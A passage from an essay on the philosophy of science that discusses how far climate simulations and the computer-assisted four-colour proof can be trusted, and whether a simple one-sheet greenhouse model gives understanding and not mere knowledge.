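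Humphreys's point doesn't show that such results are unreliable. Most people can't follow what happens inside a pocket calculator, but they can test it with sums they already know the answer to. Modellers run a similar test when they simulate the climate from 1850 onward and compare the result with the recorded climate. But this test is weaker than it looks, because modellers have often adjusted their models with the same records in mind.

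Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that when a climate model's results are wrong, testing its parts one at a time may not reveal which part is at fault. Modellers develop the separate parts, such as those for clouds, oceans and ice, together and adjust each one to work with the others, so an error in one part can hide an error in another.

A climate model can get a total right because two errors cancel. Suppose that clouds cover 60 per cent of the sky and reflect half the sunlight that hits them, so they reflect 30 per cent of all the sunlight. A model in which they cover 50 per cent of the sky but reflect 60 per cent of the light that hits them also gives 30 per cent. If someone then corrects the cloud cover to 60 per cent, the modelled clouds will reflect 36 per cent of the sunlight, and the simulation will become too cold. A modeller who looks only at the final temperature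 will think that the correction was a mistake.

In this case, satellites can measure the cover and the brightness separately, so scientists can find both errors. Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that a real model has many adjustable parts, and some can't be compared with any single measurement. They seem right that this makes errors hard to trace, and that modellers may never agree on one best model.

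But some conclusions depend much less on these details than others. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and thermometers have recorded the warming so far. A simulation of rainfall in one river valley fifty years from now depends on clouds, winds and soil, so it deserves much less trust.

### A proof too long to read

Any step in a climate model might contain a poor approximation, but a mathematical proof shouldn't contain any approximations, so it shows what happens when length is the only obstacle. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. (Each country has to be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point don't count as neighbours.) Their proof took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

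The general method is easy to follow. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. Suppose also that this map includes a country with only three neighbours. If we give its land to one of them, the map has one country fewer, so we can colour it with four colours. When we restore the country, its three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it. This contradicts the assumption that the map needs five colours, so the smallest such map can't include a country with only three neighbours.

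Appel and Haken found well over a thousand arrangements of countries, at least one of which must appear in every map. They then used a computer to show that none of these arrangements could appear in the smallest map that needs five colours, so no such map exists. Each case resembles the one with three neighbours, but most are far more complicated, and no mathematician has worked through them all by hand.

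Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that if we accept the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, we have to change what we mean by "proof". Mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, that is, to go through all of it and check each step. With this one, they had to trust that the computer had worked properly, so Tymoczko thought that their knowledge of the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment.

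Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how people check it, not what makes it a proof. This seems right, but it doesn't refute Tymoczko's point about knowledge. If the machine had malfunctioned, the mathematicians would have had no good reason to believe the theorem.

Tymoczko perhaps exaggerated how new this was. Descartes had already noticed that a person who remembers a conclusion but not the argument is relying on memory, which can also fail. By the early 1980s, about a hundred mathematicians had published the proof classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, across many thousands of journal pages. Probably nobody had read them all, and hardly any of the proof depended on computers.

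In 2005, Georges Gonthier announced that he had checked the whole proof of the four-colour theorem with a program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules. People still have to trust a machine, but the part of the program that must be correct is much shorter than the proof, and experts can read it. They can also run the check on different computers.

The proof that four colours are enough disappointed many mathematicians, even if they didn't doubt it. They also wanted to understand why the result was true, and a list of cases gave them little idea.

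### A greenhouse made of one sheet

People can pass on knowledge just by telling each other things. If a researcher says that the average for Valley, Peak and Island was 1.1 degrees, a listener with good reason to trust the researcher can know it too. But the listener won't understand why it wasn't 1.5 until they grasp the point about areas for themselves. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), holds that understanding requires a person to grasp how the pieces of information fit together. If so, Hardwig's division of labour can give a community knowledge of the climate without anyone understanding it.

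Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt each offer a way for people to understand very complicated things. In *True Enough* (2017), Elgin argues that a model can help people understand something even if parts of the model are false. She compares such a model to a sample of cloth, which shows a customer the colour and weave but not the size of the roll. De Regt says that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation.

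One example is a very simple model of the greenhouse effect. Sunlight delivers about 340 watts to each square metre, averaged over the whole Earth. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of this and absorbs the other 238 watts. To keep a steady temperature, it has to send the same amount into space as heat. A surface with no atmosphere above it would emit that much heat at about −19°C.

Now suppose the atmosphere is a single thin sheet that lets all the sunlight through but absorbs all the heat from the ground. The sheet gives off heat equally from its top and bottom. It has to send 238 watts upwards to balance the sunlight, so it also sends 238 watts down. The ground then receives 476 watts, twice as much as before. The heat that a surface gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero, so the ground has to be hotter by a factor of ⁴√2, or about 1.19. This takes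 it from about 255 to 303 degrees above absolute zero, or about 30°C.

The real average is about 15°C, and the atmosphere isn't a sheet. But anyone who has followed the argument can see why air that absorbs heat makes the ground warmer, and can say without calculating that a second sheet would make it warmer still, so the model passes de Regt's test. It also has so few parts (the Sun, the ground, the sheet and the heat that passes between them) that a person can hold all of it in mind, which nobody can do with the climate.

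Someone who shares Kvanvig's view could object that this person has grasped the model and not the climate. That would be a good objection if the model resembled the climate only in giving roughly the right temperature. A model that gave exactly 15°C for the wrong reasons, like the one in which two errors about clouds cancel out, would be more accurate but provide less understanding. However, the real atmosphere, like the one in the model, absorbs heat from the ground and sends some of it back, and instruments on the ground can measure that returning heat. Elgin's cloth sample works in the same way, because it has the same weave as the roll.

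So understanding does seem to require a grasp by someone, but not of every detail. Otherwise hardly anyone could understand a bicycle, since nobody keeps the position of every chain link in mind. What people need to grasp depends on the question. The sheet is enough to explain why carbon dioxide warms the planet, but it doesn't help explain why one region gets wetter and another drier.

Scientists use large simulations for those questions, and sometimes the output is all they have. The climate scientist Isaac Held warned in 2005 of a growing gap between simulating the climate and understanding it. He recommended that scientists study a range of models, from the very simple to the most detailed, much as biologists learn about people by studying bacteria, flies and mice. A scientist who finds that a region dries out in a detailed simulation can remove the mountains, then the seasons, then the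 land, and see which removal stops the drying.

Until someone does this, engineers may still be right to use the simulated rainfall to design a reservoir, as long as similar simulations have done well before. But if the forests upstream burn down, the engineers won't know whether the prediction still holds, because they never knew what it depended on.
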